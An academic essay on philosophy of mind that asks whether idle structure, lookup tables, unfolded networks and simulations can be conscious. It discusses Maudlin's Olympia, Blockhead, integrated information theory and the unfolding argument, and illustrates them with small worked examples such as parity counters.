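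Bishop imagines a robot, R1, whose program has the detailed functional organisation of something conscious. R1 keeps reporting the colour of a red square in front of its camera. A second robot, R2, goes through the same states in a fixed sequence. Bishop then deletes the transitions that R1 doesn't use in this run, one branching point at a time, until R1 is a copy of R2. If R1 experiences red and R2 doesn't, at least one deletion must change the experience. Bishop finds this implausible, because each deletion removes only transitions that R1 would never have made, so he concludes that R1 and R2 have the same experience.

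There are two ways to delete a branch, and they have different effects. Suppose a parity counter receives only ones, and consider what each version does at every step:

| Version | What it does at each step |
|---|---|
| Complete program | Reads the bit, then switches the letter if it is 1 and keeps the letter if it is 0 |
| Unused branch deleted | Reads the bit, then switches the letter if it is 1 and crashes if it is 0 |
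| Test deleted as well | Switches the letter |

All three versions print the same words for a stream of ones. The version that would crash still tests every bit, and the result makes it switch the letter, while the shortest version doesn't test anything. Bishop replaces each branching transition in his robot with one that doesn't branch. This removes the test along with the unused states, so it changes what the robot does on the actual run, even though he describes his robots as differing only in states they never enter. A functionalist can therefore say that R2 lacks R1's experience because R2 no longer responds to what it sees, without claiming that any idle part was responsible for the difference.

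Bishop argues that responding to the input doesn't matter. Suppose a fault makes R1's image memory hold a picture of a red square permanently, whatever the camera is pointing at. R1 no longer responds to what is in front of it, but its program receives the same numbers as before, so its experience should be the same. This seems right, and the case resembles a hallucination. But the program would respond differently if the numbers in the image memory changed. The example shows that the experience needn't depend on a working camera, but leaves open whether it depends on how the program would respond to other numbers.

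If we delete only branches that never run, we get a robot that tests its input at every step and would crash if anything unexpected happened. This robot is still a problem for functionalists. If it has R1's experience, having an experience requires much less functional organisation than they usually suppose. If it doesn't, branches that never ran made a difference to R1's experience.

### Is Olympia really running the program?

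Barnes, in *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991), argues that computation requires the input to be an active cause of the computational activity, and that Olympia doesn't meet this condition. When Olympia runs on τ, the arm moves as it does regardless of the water, whereas Klara moves as it does because of what is in the troughs. If Barnes is right, Olympia isn't computing with τ, so the sufficiency claim doesn't imply that it has a toothache.

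This is a good objection to Olympia as Maudlin describes it, but a small change to the design seems to meet Barnes's condition. Suppose the arm stops at every trough, and a lever releases it only if the water is at the expected level. The contents of the troughs now help cause each step. With no copies of Klara attached, the device only checks whether its tape is τ, and it is hard to believe that this simple check could be a toothache. If we connect the copies, the device can run π on any tape. But the copies still don't move when the tape is τ, so we again have to ask how they could matter.

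Klein's paper *Olympia and Other O-Machines* also distinguishes Olympia from an ordinary Turing machine, but accepts that Olympia computes. An O-machine is Turing's name for a machine that can get certain answers in a single step from a source outside its program. Klein argues that machines that reproduce a set series of changes are O-machines, even if they would behave like Turing machines on other inputs. He identifies a machine's basic operations by where we could intervene in it. In Pylyshyn's terms, Klara and Olympia have different functional architectures. A theory that ties consciousness to both a program and an architecture could therefore treat them differently. But such a theory gives up the view Maudlin was attacking, that running the right program is enough for consciousness, whatever runs it.

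Formal criteria for implementation make the difference more exact. Mallah, in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, starts with the usual requirements that a system's physical states map to the states of the computation, and that the system would follow the computation's rules from every mapped state, including those it never enters. He adds rules to prevent the mapping from performing computation that the system itself should perform. One rule is that the physical state standing for a computational state must not contain information about what determined that computational state at the previous step, unless the computational state itself contains that information.

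The small Olympia for parity breaks this rule. In an ordinary counter, we can't infer the last bit from a memory cell that holds O, because the counter could have reached O from E with a 1 or stayed in O with a 0. But if Olympia's arm is at position 2, we know the last state was O and the last bit was 0, since otherwise a copy would have taken over. Any device that plays back a run without reading its input has to keep track of its place in the run, so the rule seems to exclude recordings in general. It doesn't exclude the version of the parity program that crashes when it receives a 0, because that version keeps its letter in an ordinary cell and tests each bit as it comes.

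Mallah calls a program like this a "derail-able computation" and thinks it may be closely enough related to the complete one to have the same consciousness. But suppose one row of switches holds an input and another happens to be set to the correct output. If a man called Bob came by, he would work out the correct output for whatever input he found, but he isn't going to come. Mallah thinks it would be wrong to treat these switches as closely related to a real computation, because any row of switches with the right setting would do as well. If Bob were certain to come whenever the input was different, however, the switches would have roughly the same counterfactuals as Olympia. Even then, it is hard to see why a visit that doesn't happen should make the switches any more conscious.

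### Could the dispositions of the active parts be enough?

Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, sums up the difficulty: "Consciousness supervenes on activity; computation supervenes on structure." He tries to remove it by changing the account of what it is to implement a computation. On his theory, the activity of computation depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the implementing material, and extraneous structure isn't necessary.

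Something can have a disposition even when an obstacle would keep it from showing. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if somebody dropped the box. A gear that would turn if another gear pushed it still has that disposition when a piece of metal is in the way. If computing depends only on the dispositions of the parts that are changing, then hanging metal in the copies of Klara makes no difference to what Olympia is computing. Connecting the copies makes no difference either, because the arm has the same dispositions whether or not they are connected, and those dispositions are nothing like Klara's.

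Gary Bartlett rejected this solution in his 2012 paper "Computational Theories of Conscious Experience: Between a Rock and a Hard Place". He thinks a genuine computing system has to be sensitive to its input, because otherwise rocks and pails of water could perform any computation, including one sufficient for a mind. He also agrees that this requirement conflicts with the intuitive idea that experience depends on physical activity alone, and he thinks Klein's theory fails to preserve both. Computationalists would then have to accept either that experience is almost everywhere or that idle structure matters.

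The parity counter shows why keeping both is difficult. An active logic gate's own construction determines how it would respond to other signals, whereas a stored program's response to other inputs usually depends on instructions elsewhere in memory. When the counter receives only ones, the instruction for zeros is idle, and nothing in the active circuits contains it. If that instruction is extraneous, the version that would crash performs the same computing activity as the complete program. If it isn't, computation depends on something inactive. Klein's proposal seems to work better for machines whose active parts determine their own responses to other inputs, as neurons largely do.

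Maudlin reaches a similar requirement. He allows that running a certain kind of program may be necessary for consciousness or intelligence, but says that, if so, the physical activity itself must support the counterfactuals. He compares Olympia to a film and each motionless copy of Klara to a single frame.

### Accepting that idle parts matter

A functionalist can also reject supervenience on activity, as Mallah does. He counters the intuition behind it with another, that feedback loops and if-then relations are important to consciousness, and these can depend on inactive parts. He adds that inactive parts still obey the laws of dynamics. Forces that cancel out still act on a motionless part, and it would move if one of them changed.

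That is true of every object, including the pieces of metal and any furniture in the room, so it doesn't explain how Olympia's toothache could depend on gears that have no effect on the arm. Functionalists do better to say that the copies help to make it the case that Olympia is running π, but don't *cause* the toothache. Laws and institutions that are doing nothing at the moment help to make a piece of paper money in much the same way. But being money doesn't feel like anything, and it is much less natural to think that a pain could depend on such background facts.

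Chrisley's talk *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* responds to another objection, which he attributes to Bishop. The objection is that this kind of functionalism can't be physicalist, because it allows two systems that differ only in their counterfactuals to differ in experience. Chrisley rejects this conclusion. An obvious reason to reject it is that systems with different counterfactuals also differ physically, since one has an extra branch in its memory or an extra machine at the end of a chain. This functionalist can therefore remain a physicalist, but has to accept that experience can depend on physical parts that are inactive at the time.

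Functionalists can at least avoid some of the stranger consequences. Mallah describes a computer with a monitor that would force it back into a fixed sequence of states if it ever departed from that sequence. It never does, so the monitor never intervenes. The computer and monitor together have the wrong counterfactuals, but the computer itself is exactly like a normal one. Mallah therefore leaves the monitor out of the mapping and treats its actions as inputs that happen to change nothing. We could treat the pieces of metal in Olympia the same way, since they are additions that do nothing on this run. The rusted chains are harder to deal with, because leaving something out of the mapping can't restore a broken connection.

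Mallah also replies to the gradual deletions in Bishop's argument, claiming that a person's consciousness could shrink without their being able to notice. He imagines removing a brain piece by piece while the remaining part, by extreme luck, receives exactly the signals that the missing pieces would have sent. The remaining part does what it would have done anyway, so it never registers a change. Yet the last few neurons can't have the whole experience. If Mallah is right, we can't argue that R1 and R2 must have the same experience on the grounds that a person would notice theirs fading. But the removed pieces of brain were active, so the case doesn't show that deleting *idle* branches would have any effect. As Mallah admits, it also undermines a popular argument for computationalism, in which somebody replaces a person's neurons with chips one by one and the person notices nothing.

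### The view that only actual activity matters

In *Conscious Computations*, Hardcastle rejects Maudlin's conclusion by distinguishing an algorithm from the computations a system actually performs. She imagines a water machine that can multiply any two numbers but only receives pairs in which one number is zero. Its output is always zero, so it looks like a device that computes a constant function. It counts as running a multiplication program only because of tanks and floats that it never uses. She argues that Maudlin's reasoning would also rule out a computational theory of multiplication, which is absurd.

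On her view, running a program depends on unused parts, but performing a particular computation depends only on what happens. Similarly, being a conscious *system* requires the capacity to be in other conscious states if given other inputs, while being in a conscious *state* does not. So she accepts that the arm alone, without any copies of Klara, is in φ, though it isn't a conscious system.

The comparison with multiplication leaves out how pain feels, which is what makes the case of pain difficult. We can accept that whether a machine is multiplying depends on some unused tanks, because multiplying needn't feel like anything. If the arm alone can be in φ, the necessity claim is false. Hardcastle says that being in a particular conscious state just is exhibiting the right input-output pair, and that any number of algorithms are compatible with the same pair. On that view, the program no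 longer explains why the system is in φ.

Hardcastle accepts that, on her view, if the wind blew the leaves in her garden into a pattern that matched the state of her brain when she woke up, the leaves would briefly have the same experience. Bishop thinks such consequences refute functionalism, because they would mean that far too many things have experience. Hardcastle thinks they follow from materialism, and she finds them no less plausible than other claims about consciousness.

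How many things would be conscious depends on how closely their activity has to match a brain's. Maudlin discusses a story by Arnold Zuboff in which someone scatters a brain's neurons across the universe and gives each one a cartridge that makes it fire at the right moment. The neurons fire in the original pattern, but none makes another fire. Someone who thinks only actual activity matters can still require the events to cause one another in the right way. That would rule out the scattered neurons, and also the leaves, if the wind put each in place separately. It would also rule out Maudlin's arm, because nothing in the troughs affects what the arm does next.

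This version is more plausible than Hardcastle's, but it needs an account of causation that doesn't make idle parts relevant again. Suppose neuron A makes neuron B fire, and a spare neuron would have done so if A had been silent. B would have fired even without A, yet A still caused B to fire. Philosophers call this preemption, a well-known problem for theories that define causation by a simple counterfactual. Preemption helps the activity view in one respect, because the spare neuron changes the counterfactuals without changing what caused what. But the view's defenders have to say what causation is, and most accounts refer to what would have happened in other circumstances.

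Silent neurons raise a further difficulty for the activity view. If one neuron fires because another has stopped inhibiting it, the second neuron's silence seems to be part of the explanation, so defenders of the view have to decide whether that neuron was idle. Integrated information theory holds that inactive elements can contribute to a conscious state, but for different reasons.

### How this applies to unreachable code

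Each copy of Klara would start running if the tape were different, and removing the copies changes Olympia's minimal machine. The copies therefore aren't unreachable code, so Maudlin's argument doesn't show that functionalists are wrong to ignore unreachable code.

The same answer follows if experience supervenes on activity. If an instruction never runs and nothing else responds to its presence, removing it leaves the program's activity unchanged. Maudlin and the functionalists can agree about this instruction, though they disagree about Olympia's copies. But unused code can affect what the machine does if its presence shifts a loop in memory or changes a checksum. Supervenience then allows a difference in experience but doesn't require one.

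The argument doesn't support radical structuralism, because Maudlin assumes that an inert addition can't change a conscious state. It gives some support to the moderate structural view. If we don't count time as an output, Klara and Olympia have the same complete behaviour and therefore the same minimal machine, but Maudlin's premises allow Klara to have a toothache when Olympia doesn't.

The two approaches could disagree about program Q, which checks its cell for a 2 at every step but never runs the instruction that prints "error". The minimal machine leaves out both the check and the instruction. Someone who thinks that only actual activity matters can dismiss the print instruction because it never runs, but they can't dismiss the check this way, because Q runs it and P doesn't. They need another reason to ignore the check, or they must accept that a safety check that always passes could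 change how a toothache feels.

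## Can two systems respond alike to every input and still differ in mind?

Anyone who would attribute a toothache to Klara but not to Olympia accepts a moderate structural view. But Olympia isn't the cleanest test of this view, because the case also raises the puzzle about idle parts. Philosophers have argued about the view more directly using a machine that looks up all its answers in a table, and scientists have done so using networks that do the same job with and without loops.

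### A mind in a table

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that could pass for a person in a typed conversation. Its programmers write down every possible conversation, up to some length, in which one party's remarks all make sense. When a judge types remark A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second remark, B. If the judge replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth remark of one of them. With a complete list, the machine has a sensible reply to anything, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster.

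He used the machine to defend psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. If this is right, two systems could respond alike to every stimulus they receive, and to every one they might have received, even though only one of them is intelligent.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. This is somewhat plausible if the list contains only remarks written in advance, because the machine couldn't discuss this morning's news. But we can imagine a list that covers everything the senses take in.

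In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar imagines that surgeons remove your brain and connect your nerves by radio to a computer running a workbook of spreadsheets. At each moment, the computer finds the current state of your senses in the first column of the open sheet. It sends your muscles the signals listed in that row's second column, then opens the sheet whose number appears in the third. The sheets are so complete that, whatever happens to your body, it does exactly what it would have done with your brain. Philosophers call the resulting creature Blockhead.

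Nobody could build one. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *GAZP vs. GLUT*, where GLUT stands for "giant lookup table", counts the entries needed for conversations of twenty remarks, each of ten words, using the 850 words of Basic English:

$$850^{20\times 10}\approx 7.6\times 10^{585}$$

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A table for the senses would be even larger. Suppose a creature had only ten receptors, each either on or off, and the computer read them ten times a second. There would be 2^10 possible inputs at each step, and this many possible histories in one minute:

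$$(2^{10})^{600}=2^{6000}\approx 10^{1806}$$

### Shrinking the table

A workbook for the parity counter shows what a table of this kind has in common with an ordinary program. If we use a separate sheet for every history, a stream of twenty bits requires 1,048,575 sheets. But most of them are redundant, because all that matters is whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. If the third column can send the computer back to a sheet it has already used, two sheets are enough for streams of any length:

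| Open sheet | Bit received | Print | Next sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | even | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | odd | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | odd | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | even | 1 |

A giant lookup table is a machine table, which is what early functionalists used to define mental states, so "it's only a table" isn't much of an objection by itself. Merging the table's states whenever they give the same outputs for all future inputs turns it step by step into the minimal machine, and it is hard to see at which step an unintelligent system would become intelligent.

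Even after the sheets are merged, each one still corresponds to a person's total state, the feature that led many functionalists to give up machine tables. Many of Blockhead's sheets might correspond to someone who believes that it is raining, but no part of those sheets need be that belief. A functionalist who requires several states to interact within one mind therefore has a reason to deny that Blockhead has a mind. That reason concerns functional organisation that no one could detect from the inputs and outputs.

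Pelczar offers a partial answer. Someone who hears a rooster crow infers that the sun is about to rise only if this new belief depends on earlier ones. Pelczar thinks we can identify each belief with a pattern in how a brain's outputs depend on its inputs, and that these patterns depend on one another in Blockhead just as they do in us. On this view, Blockhead makes inferences in the sense that some of its beliefs depend counterfactually on others. It is less clear whether one belief *produces* another in the workbook, since a single column of numbers determines every move between sheets.

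### Is canonical functionalism a form of behaviourism?

Canonical functionalists can't treat Blockhead as a special case, because it has the same complete behaviour as the brain it replaced and therefore, by the minimal machine theorem, the same functional organisation. Kanai and Ma exclude only simpler tables, such as one that maps each current input to an output and keeps no record of the past. They say that anyone who accepts that the organisation is the same but denies that the consciousness is the same has to name the further property that the table lacks, though they don't endorse the claim that complete tables are conscious.

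Kanai and Ma reply to the charge of behaviourism by saying that their view covers every possible history, but this doesn't answer Block. Under his definition of psychologism, two systems can differ in intelligence even if they match in all their counterfactual behaviour. Canonical functionalism denies the same doctrine about consciousness.

A traditional behaviourist identifies pain with a tendency to wince and complain, while a canonical functionalist identifies it with a state defined by its relations to other states. But complete behaviour determines those states and their relations, so the two views needn't disagree about which creatures are in pain. Canonical functionalism seems to agree with behaviourism that behaviour settles the facts about a mind, but not about what a mental state is.

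Whether two systems respond alike to every input depends on where the interface is drawn. Suppose a disease has paralysed someone completely. If the only outputs are bodily movements, the output is the same after every input, so this person's minimal machine has one state, whatever they are thinking. Any two such people would then have the same mind, which is absurd. A canonical functionalist can avoid this by putting the interface at the edge of the brain instead of the body. The signals that leave the motor neurons would then count as outputs even if no muscle responded.

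### Pelczar's defence of Blockhead

Pelczar draws the boundary there too. On his "perimetric functionalism", your beliefs and desires consist in the states of your brain's sensory and motor neurons and in how the motor states depend on earlier sensory states. What lies between them doesn't matter as long as it maintains this dependence. A paralysed person with a brain like yours therefore believes what you believe, and so does Blockhead. A robot would too if its artificial network had the same input-output properties, however it worked inside.

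His causal argument for this is short:

1. Our beliefs, desires and other cognitive features are primarily responsible for our intelligent behaviour and our dispositions to it.
2. The features primarily responsible for these are the input-output features of our brains.
3. So our cognitive features are input-output features of our brains.

Pelczar uses "primarily responsible" to mean that these features typically cause the behaviour immediately and sustain the dispositions directly. That makes the first premise doubtful. If I take an umbrella because I believe it is raining, the belief seems to cause my action only indirectly, through a desire to stay dry, an intention and a command to my arm. A belief also arguably helps to explain a brain's disposition to respond to rain in a certain way, so it is odd to treat the disposition as the belief. Pelczar replies that critics need a positive reason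 to think that inner wiring is necessary for cognition.

Pelczar also argues that natural selection favoured brains for disposing bodies to behave in useful ways, and that wiring mattered mainly because it produced those dispositions. If selection also favoured brains for thinking, he reasons, then thinking must be the same thing as disposing bodies to behave in those ways. But selection could have favoured one particular way of controlling a body, and Pelczar admits that his argument does not rule this out.

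Philosophers' reasons for excluding Blockhead are weaker than they first appear. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson object that its responses are mostly written down in advance, so its earlier states don't shape its later ones in the right way. But which sheet is open depends on which sheets were open before and on what the senses have received. Pelczar adds that if a demon had written down all your possible responses before you were born, you would still have a mind. Others object that Blockhead's search is hopelessly inefficient, and Jens Kipper objects that intelligence requires compressing data. Pelczar treats both objections as demands for economy. Our own brains are presumably less efficient than some possible brains, and we don't conclude that we can't think.

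Pelczar considers an inner change that no output could reveal. Suppose that a region X in your brain is always in one state when you believe something and in another when you believe the opposite. Surgeons flip X, but also alter its connections so that the flip affects nothing else. He thinks your belief stays the same. He compares X to a wooden rod that normally turns a magnet and so produces an electric field. If we loosen the rod from the magnet, turning it no longer produces a field, even though it always did before. The comparison works for a region that has lost all its influence. But the parts inside Blockhead still have theirs, so we learn little from the comparison about whether it matters how they exert it.

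Pelczar treats consciousness separately. He argues that the laws of nature make anything with your brain's input-output properties have your experiences, though he doesn't identify experiences with those properties. He adapts an argument by Chalmers. Blocky is physically like you, except that a workbook replaces his visual cortex. A switch can swap the workbook for your natural cortex. If Blocky experienced colours differently from you, flipping the switch back and forth would repeatedly change his colour experience. Yet his beliefs wouldn't change, so he would go on believing that his experience was steady. Pelczar argues that a sane and sober person couldn't miss such a dramatic change, so Blocky must experience colours as you do.

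The argument is fairly persuasive for Blocky, because the rest of his brain is still there to notice changes, but much less so for Blockhead, who has only the workbook left. To claim that Blockhead would notice a change, we have to assume that a workbook with the right inputs and outputs has beliefs, which his critics dispute.

### Where the table came from

Yudkowsky asks how such a table could have come to exist. A table whose outputs match a human's is extraordinarily improbable, so something must explain it. The obvious explanation is that somebody simulated a brain's response to every possible history and recorded the results. In that case, he suggests, the table's words about consciousness come from a conscious being, as the words from a mobile phone do, though the being behind the table existed in the past. He also points out that computing the table would have created an enormous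 number of simulated people, some of them in terrible pain.

If somebody generated every possible lookup table and picked the right one, whatever guided the choice would be the source of the table's conversation. Yudkowsky allows that a person might draw the right table from a bin by pure chance. He thinks that table wouldn't be conscious, because "there's got to be more to it than inputs and outputs".

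This takes away one reason for believing that Blockhead is conscious. We normally treat a creature's talk about its experiences as evidence that it has them, but a history like the phone's can explain the talk without supposing that the table has experiences. That doesn't show that the table has none. Two identical tables, one computed from a brain and the other produced by chance, would work exactly alike from now on, so a functionalist who thinks Blockhead is conscious will think both tables are. Yudkowsky offers his view of the pure-chance case as an opinion, and one commenter on the post had no objection to conscious tables.

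### How IIT measures causal structure

Integrated information theory (IIT) gives a precise reason why a lookup table might lack a mind even if it responds exactly as a brain with a mind does. The theory starts with experience and works towards physics. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) holds that every experience is for the one who has it, and is specific, unitary, definite and structured. Whatever supports the experience must have a physical counterpart of each property. The theory defines these counterparts in terms of cause-effect power, which it holds a system must have to exist physically.

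The calculation starts from a set of units, such as neurons that are on or off, and goes roughly as follows:

1. Set the units into every possible combination of states and record the probabilities of what follows.
2. Compare what follows from the system's current state with the average over all its states, and do the same for what could have led to it.
3. Divide the units into parts, replace the influences that cross the divide with noise, and find the division that makes the least difference. The size of that difference is the system's integrated information.
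4. Among overlapping sets of units, choose the set with the most integrated information.
5. Work out what each part of that set specifies about the whole, and how these causes and effects overlap.

According to the review *Integrated information theory* (2026), the calculation yields the system's integrated information, its cause-effect structure, and the total integrated information of that structure. IIT identifies the cause-effect structure with the quality of an experience. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025) explains that researchers can do the full calculation only for very small networks, typically of three to six units. A network of *n* on-off units has 2^n states, and the number of ways to divide it also grows exponentially.

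### States that never occur

The calculation starts by setting the units to *every* possible state, including states the system would never reach by itself. A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose two networks each have two units, A and B, and no inputs. In the first, the swap network, each unit copies the other. In the second, the reset network, both units switch off at every step.

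| A and B now | Swap network, next | Reset network, next |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 01 | 10 | 00 |
| 10 | 01 | 00 |
| 11 | 11 | 00 |

If both networks start at 00, they stay there forever, so a lamp showing the state of A never lights up in either. They have the same activity and the same complete behaviour, and each has a minimal machine with one state.

IIT calculates how strongly a state *s* specifies the state *t* that follows it, compared with the average over all N states:

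$$p(t\,|\,s)\,\log_2\frac{p(t\,|\,s)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s'}p(t\,|\,s')}$$

In the swap network, only one of the four states leads to 00, so the average is 1/4 and the result is 2 bits. In the reset network, all four lead to 00, so the average is 1 and the result is 0 bits. The swap network's effects are also integrated. If noise replaced B's influence on A, the probability of getting 00 from 00 would fall from 1 to 1/2, a loss of 1 bit. In the reset network, the same noise would leave that probability at 1, because every state leads to 00. The entire difference comes from the rows for 01, 10 and 11, states that neither network ever reaches.

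IIT is therefore a worked-out theory in which idle structure matters. It rejects the supervenience premise in Maudlin's argument, because it allows two systems with the same activity to have different experiences. According to Albantakis, IIT predicts that silent neurons may contribute to an experience if their connections still work, and that changing the connections within the conscious part of a brain should change experience even if the activity stays the same. Researchers are currently testing the first prediction.

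The theory's supporters defend this by noting that if nothing in the swap network ever changes, we can't learn which unit affects which just by watching it. We have to intervene, and the results reveal powers that the units have all along. A critic can accept that the units have these powers and still doubt that a pain could depend on them while they go unused. IIT doesn't remove that doubt, but it gives an exact account of what someone who rejects it could believe.

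Albantakis says the theory also explains why the cerebellum contributes nothing to experience, even though it has more neurons than the cortex and is connected to the rest of the brain. Its explanation is that the cerebellum consists largely of separate modules through which signals pass in one direction.

### The same states with and without feedback

A one-way arrangement can sometimes do the same job as one with feedback. Consider a counter that goes through four states in a cycle, A, B, C, D and back to A, storing them in two on-off elements. We can encode the states in either of these ways:

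| | A | B | C | D | Rule for the left element | Rule for the right element |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First counter | 00 | 01 | 11 | 10 | Copy the right element | Take the opposite of the left element |
| Second counter | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | Flip if the right element is 1 | Always flip |

Both counters have two elements and go through the same four functional states in the same order. In the first counter, each element affects the other. In the second, the right element affects the left, but the left never affects the right, so cutting the link from left to right changes nothing. IIT therefore assigns no integrated information to the second counter as a whole, though it assigns some to the first.

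In *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019), Jake Hanson and Sara Walker objected that IIT makes consciousness depend on functionally arbitrary labels. *No Substitute for Functionalism*, by Natesh Ganesh, discusses their example of a tollbooth that cycles through eight states. The last state is 100 in the version with feedback and 111 in the version without it.

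"Labels" is a slightly misleading word here, because turning the first counter into the second requires rewiring it so that one element stops responding to the other. Just writing 10 where we had written 11 would change nothing in the counter. IIT's supporters can reply that the rewiring is the kind of physical difference they think matters. Hanson and Walker's argument then shows that IIT isn't a functionalist theory, which its supporters already accept. The objection is stronger if no evidence could show that the rewiring makes a difference to experience.

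### The unfolding argument

Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger and colleagues (2019) press that objection against all causal structure theories in *The unfolding argument*. These theories hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts act on one another and not only on the function they compute. IIT is the best-known example.

To unfold a network with loops, we replace its repeated use of the same parts with a series of copies, one for each step. Kanai and Ma illustrate this with a device that has two registers, x and y, and receives a bit u at each step:

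$$x_{t+1}=y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=x_t\oplus u_t$$

Its output is x. If both registers start at 0, the output is the parity of every other bit, ending with the one received two steps earlier. We can unfold the device into separate nodes for x and y at every step, each of which does its work once and passes the result on. Or we can store the answers in a table. To handle all streams of up to twenty bits, these three devices need:

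| Device | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Recurrent | 2 registers, used again at every step |
| Unfolded | 42 nodes, each used once |
| Table | 2,097,151 entries |

All three give the same outputs. Doerig and colleagues argue from cases like this in four premises:

1. Science relies on physical measurements, and the study of consciousness relies on people's reports about their experiences.
2. For any recurrent system with a given input-output function, there are feedforward systems with the same function, and vice versa.
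3. No experiment can distinguish systems with the same input-output function, unless it measures their internal workings.
4. We can't use measurements of brain activity as indicators of consciousness from the start, because the physical basis of consciousness is what we want to discover.

Suppose a recurrent system and its unfolded twin both report seeing red. If we accept both reports, a causal structure theory is false, because it implies that the twin has no experience. If we dismiss the twin's report, Doerig and colleagues say the theory is outside science, because no possible report could count against it.

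The second premise holds only up to a limit. An unfolded device built for twenty steps runs out of nodes at the twenty-first, while the recurrent one keeps working. If the interface includes streams of every length, the two have different minimal machines. This probably doesn't protect causal structure theories from the argument, since lifespans are finite and we could unfold a brain for a hundred years. In 2021, Marius Usher argued more broadly that the equivalence covers only static functions from inputs to outputs, and not patterns over time or responses to structural damage. That is a good reason for functionalists to widen the interface. But a defender of the argument can design a twin that also matches in timing, and the third premise already sets aside internal matters such as damage.

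Other replies concern what counts as evidence. In *Brain states matter* (2020), Kleiner held that the argument rests on a very strong assumption. Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Andrew Haun objected the same year that it relies on a functionalist or behaviourist approach to consciousness. Albantakis holds that we can validate theories of consciousness only through our own experience, in healthy adults who can report it. On this view, a scientist could test IIT on healthy people, whose reports we have good reason to trust, and then apply it to stranger systems if it explained the human data better than its rivals.

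This seems a reasonable way to do science, since we accept what well-tested theories imply about places we can't visit. It works less well if a rival theory fits the human data equally well but implies the opposite about unfolded systems. But functionalists have the same difficulty. No report from the unfolded twin could show that it is conscious, because it would say the same thing either way. So the argument doesn't favour functionalism over IIT unless we already have a reason to believe what the twin says.

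### Substitutions

Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel generalised the argument in *Falsification and consciousness*. They describe a test of a theory as a comparison between two results. From data about a system's insides, the theory predicts which experiences it might be having. From its reports or behaviour, the experimenter infers which experience it is having. If *o* is the complete set of data, the theory is false when

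$$\mathrm{inf}(o)\notin \mathrm{pred}(o)$$

A substitution replaces one system with another that gives the same reports but for which the theory predicts an incompatible experience. The experimenter infers the same experience from the same reports, so the theory's predictions can't both match the inference. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that if we can vary a system's internal workings while keeping its reports fixed, either every such inference is wrong or any theory that makes differing predictions is already false. They also describe the opposite problem, in which predictions and inferences depend strictly on each other, so no experiment could produce a mismatch and the theory is unfalsifiable.

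Ganesh replies on behalf of functionalism that changing a system's insides changes the data that go into a prediction but needn't change the prediction. Suppose two recurrent networks have different numbers of hidden neurons but give the same outputs for all inputs. A theory that linked consciousness to the number of hidden neurons would predict different experiences for the two, and replacing one network with the other would refute it. A functionalist first translates each hidden state into a functional state, defined by its relations to inputs, outputs and other functional states. If the networks have the same functional states, the functionalist theory makes the same prediction for both. Ganesh makes the same point about the tollbooth, where a functionalist treats 100 in one version and 111 in the other as the same state.

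This works if functional states are the states of the minimal machine, but it doesn't work for every kind of functionalism. The four-state and two-state parity counters give the same reports, but a functionalist who counts every transition as part of the mind could predict different experiences for them. That theory would be open to substitution in the same way as IIT.

A theory on which complete behaviour settles the facts about experience is immune to the unfolding argument, because it can never make different predictions for systems that give the same reports in response to every input. But it must then accept that Blockhead has the same experience as a person who behaves identically. A theory that excludes Blockhead because of how it works inside will contradict Blockhead's reports, and this has to be justified by something other than reports. Block's intuition that Blockhead is no more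 intelligent than a toaster therefore conflicts with the unfolding argument. Someone who finds both convincing has to give up one of them, or argue that ordinary human evidence is enough to justify a theory about internal workings.

In 2025 Klincewicz and many colleagues challenged the testability of IIT, and Tononi and colleagues defended it. Albantakis mentions a distinction between "weak" IIT, which looks for measurable correlates of integrated information in brains, and "strong" IIT, which identifies every experience with a cause-effect structure. The unfolding argument is a problem for strong IIT, because the strong version applies to unfolded networks and tables as well as brains.

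Kanai and Ma try to separate these systems on functionalist grounds. In the device with two registers, one lasting component plays the role of y at every step. If an experimenter holds it at 1, the output becomes 1 at the next step and stays there. The unfolded device has no such component, so the experimenter would have to set y separately at every step to get the same effect. A table has no component for y unless someone builds one in. Their enriched account includes these internal interventions, so it assigns the three devices different organisations.

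Kanai and Ma overstate their case when they conclude that the unfolding argument "loses its grip". Doerig and colleagues argued that reports could not show that the difference between the devices matters to consciousness, and they never denied that we can find that difference by looking inside. Kanai and Ma themselves leave open whether the lasting component matters to consciousness.

### Simulated minds

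A computer that simulates the brain neuron by neuron would keep much more of the brain's organisation than a table or an unfolded network does. A familiar objection is that a simulated brain has no experiences, just as simulated water doesn't make a computer wet. Kanai and Ma reply that simulated water can make a simulated body float, so we have to ask which causal relations the simulation really contains. In the loose sense, one system simulates another if an observer can interpret its states as standing for the other's. But for a computer to *realise* a brain's organisation, the corresponding states must be real divisions within the computer, with the right transitions and the right responses to intervention.

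Their main result is conditional. Suppose a property Q depends only on this organisation, and a computer M realises the organisation of a brain B. Then:

$$Q(M)=Q(B)$$

They admit that the proof follows almost immediately from the definitions. The only hard questions are whether consciousness depends only on organisation and whether any computer realises the right organisation. Still, the result does show that a critic who objects that "it's only a simulation" has to say what the simulation lacks.

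According to integrated information theory (IIT), two systems can respond alike to every input and still differ in experience. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Graham Findlay and colleagues (2024) applied the theory to pairs of systems made of simple on-off units. In each pair, one system was a basic stored-program computer that simulated the other with full functional equivalence. They found that the computer did not have the same cause-effect structure as the system it simulated and so, according to IIT, did not have the same experience. They also argued that this holds whatever function the simulated system computes. The program can copy another network's transitions exactly, but it doesn't change how the computer's own units are wired.

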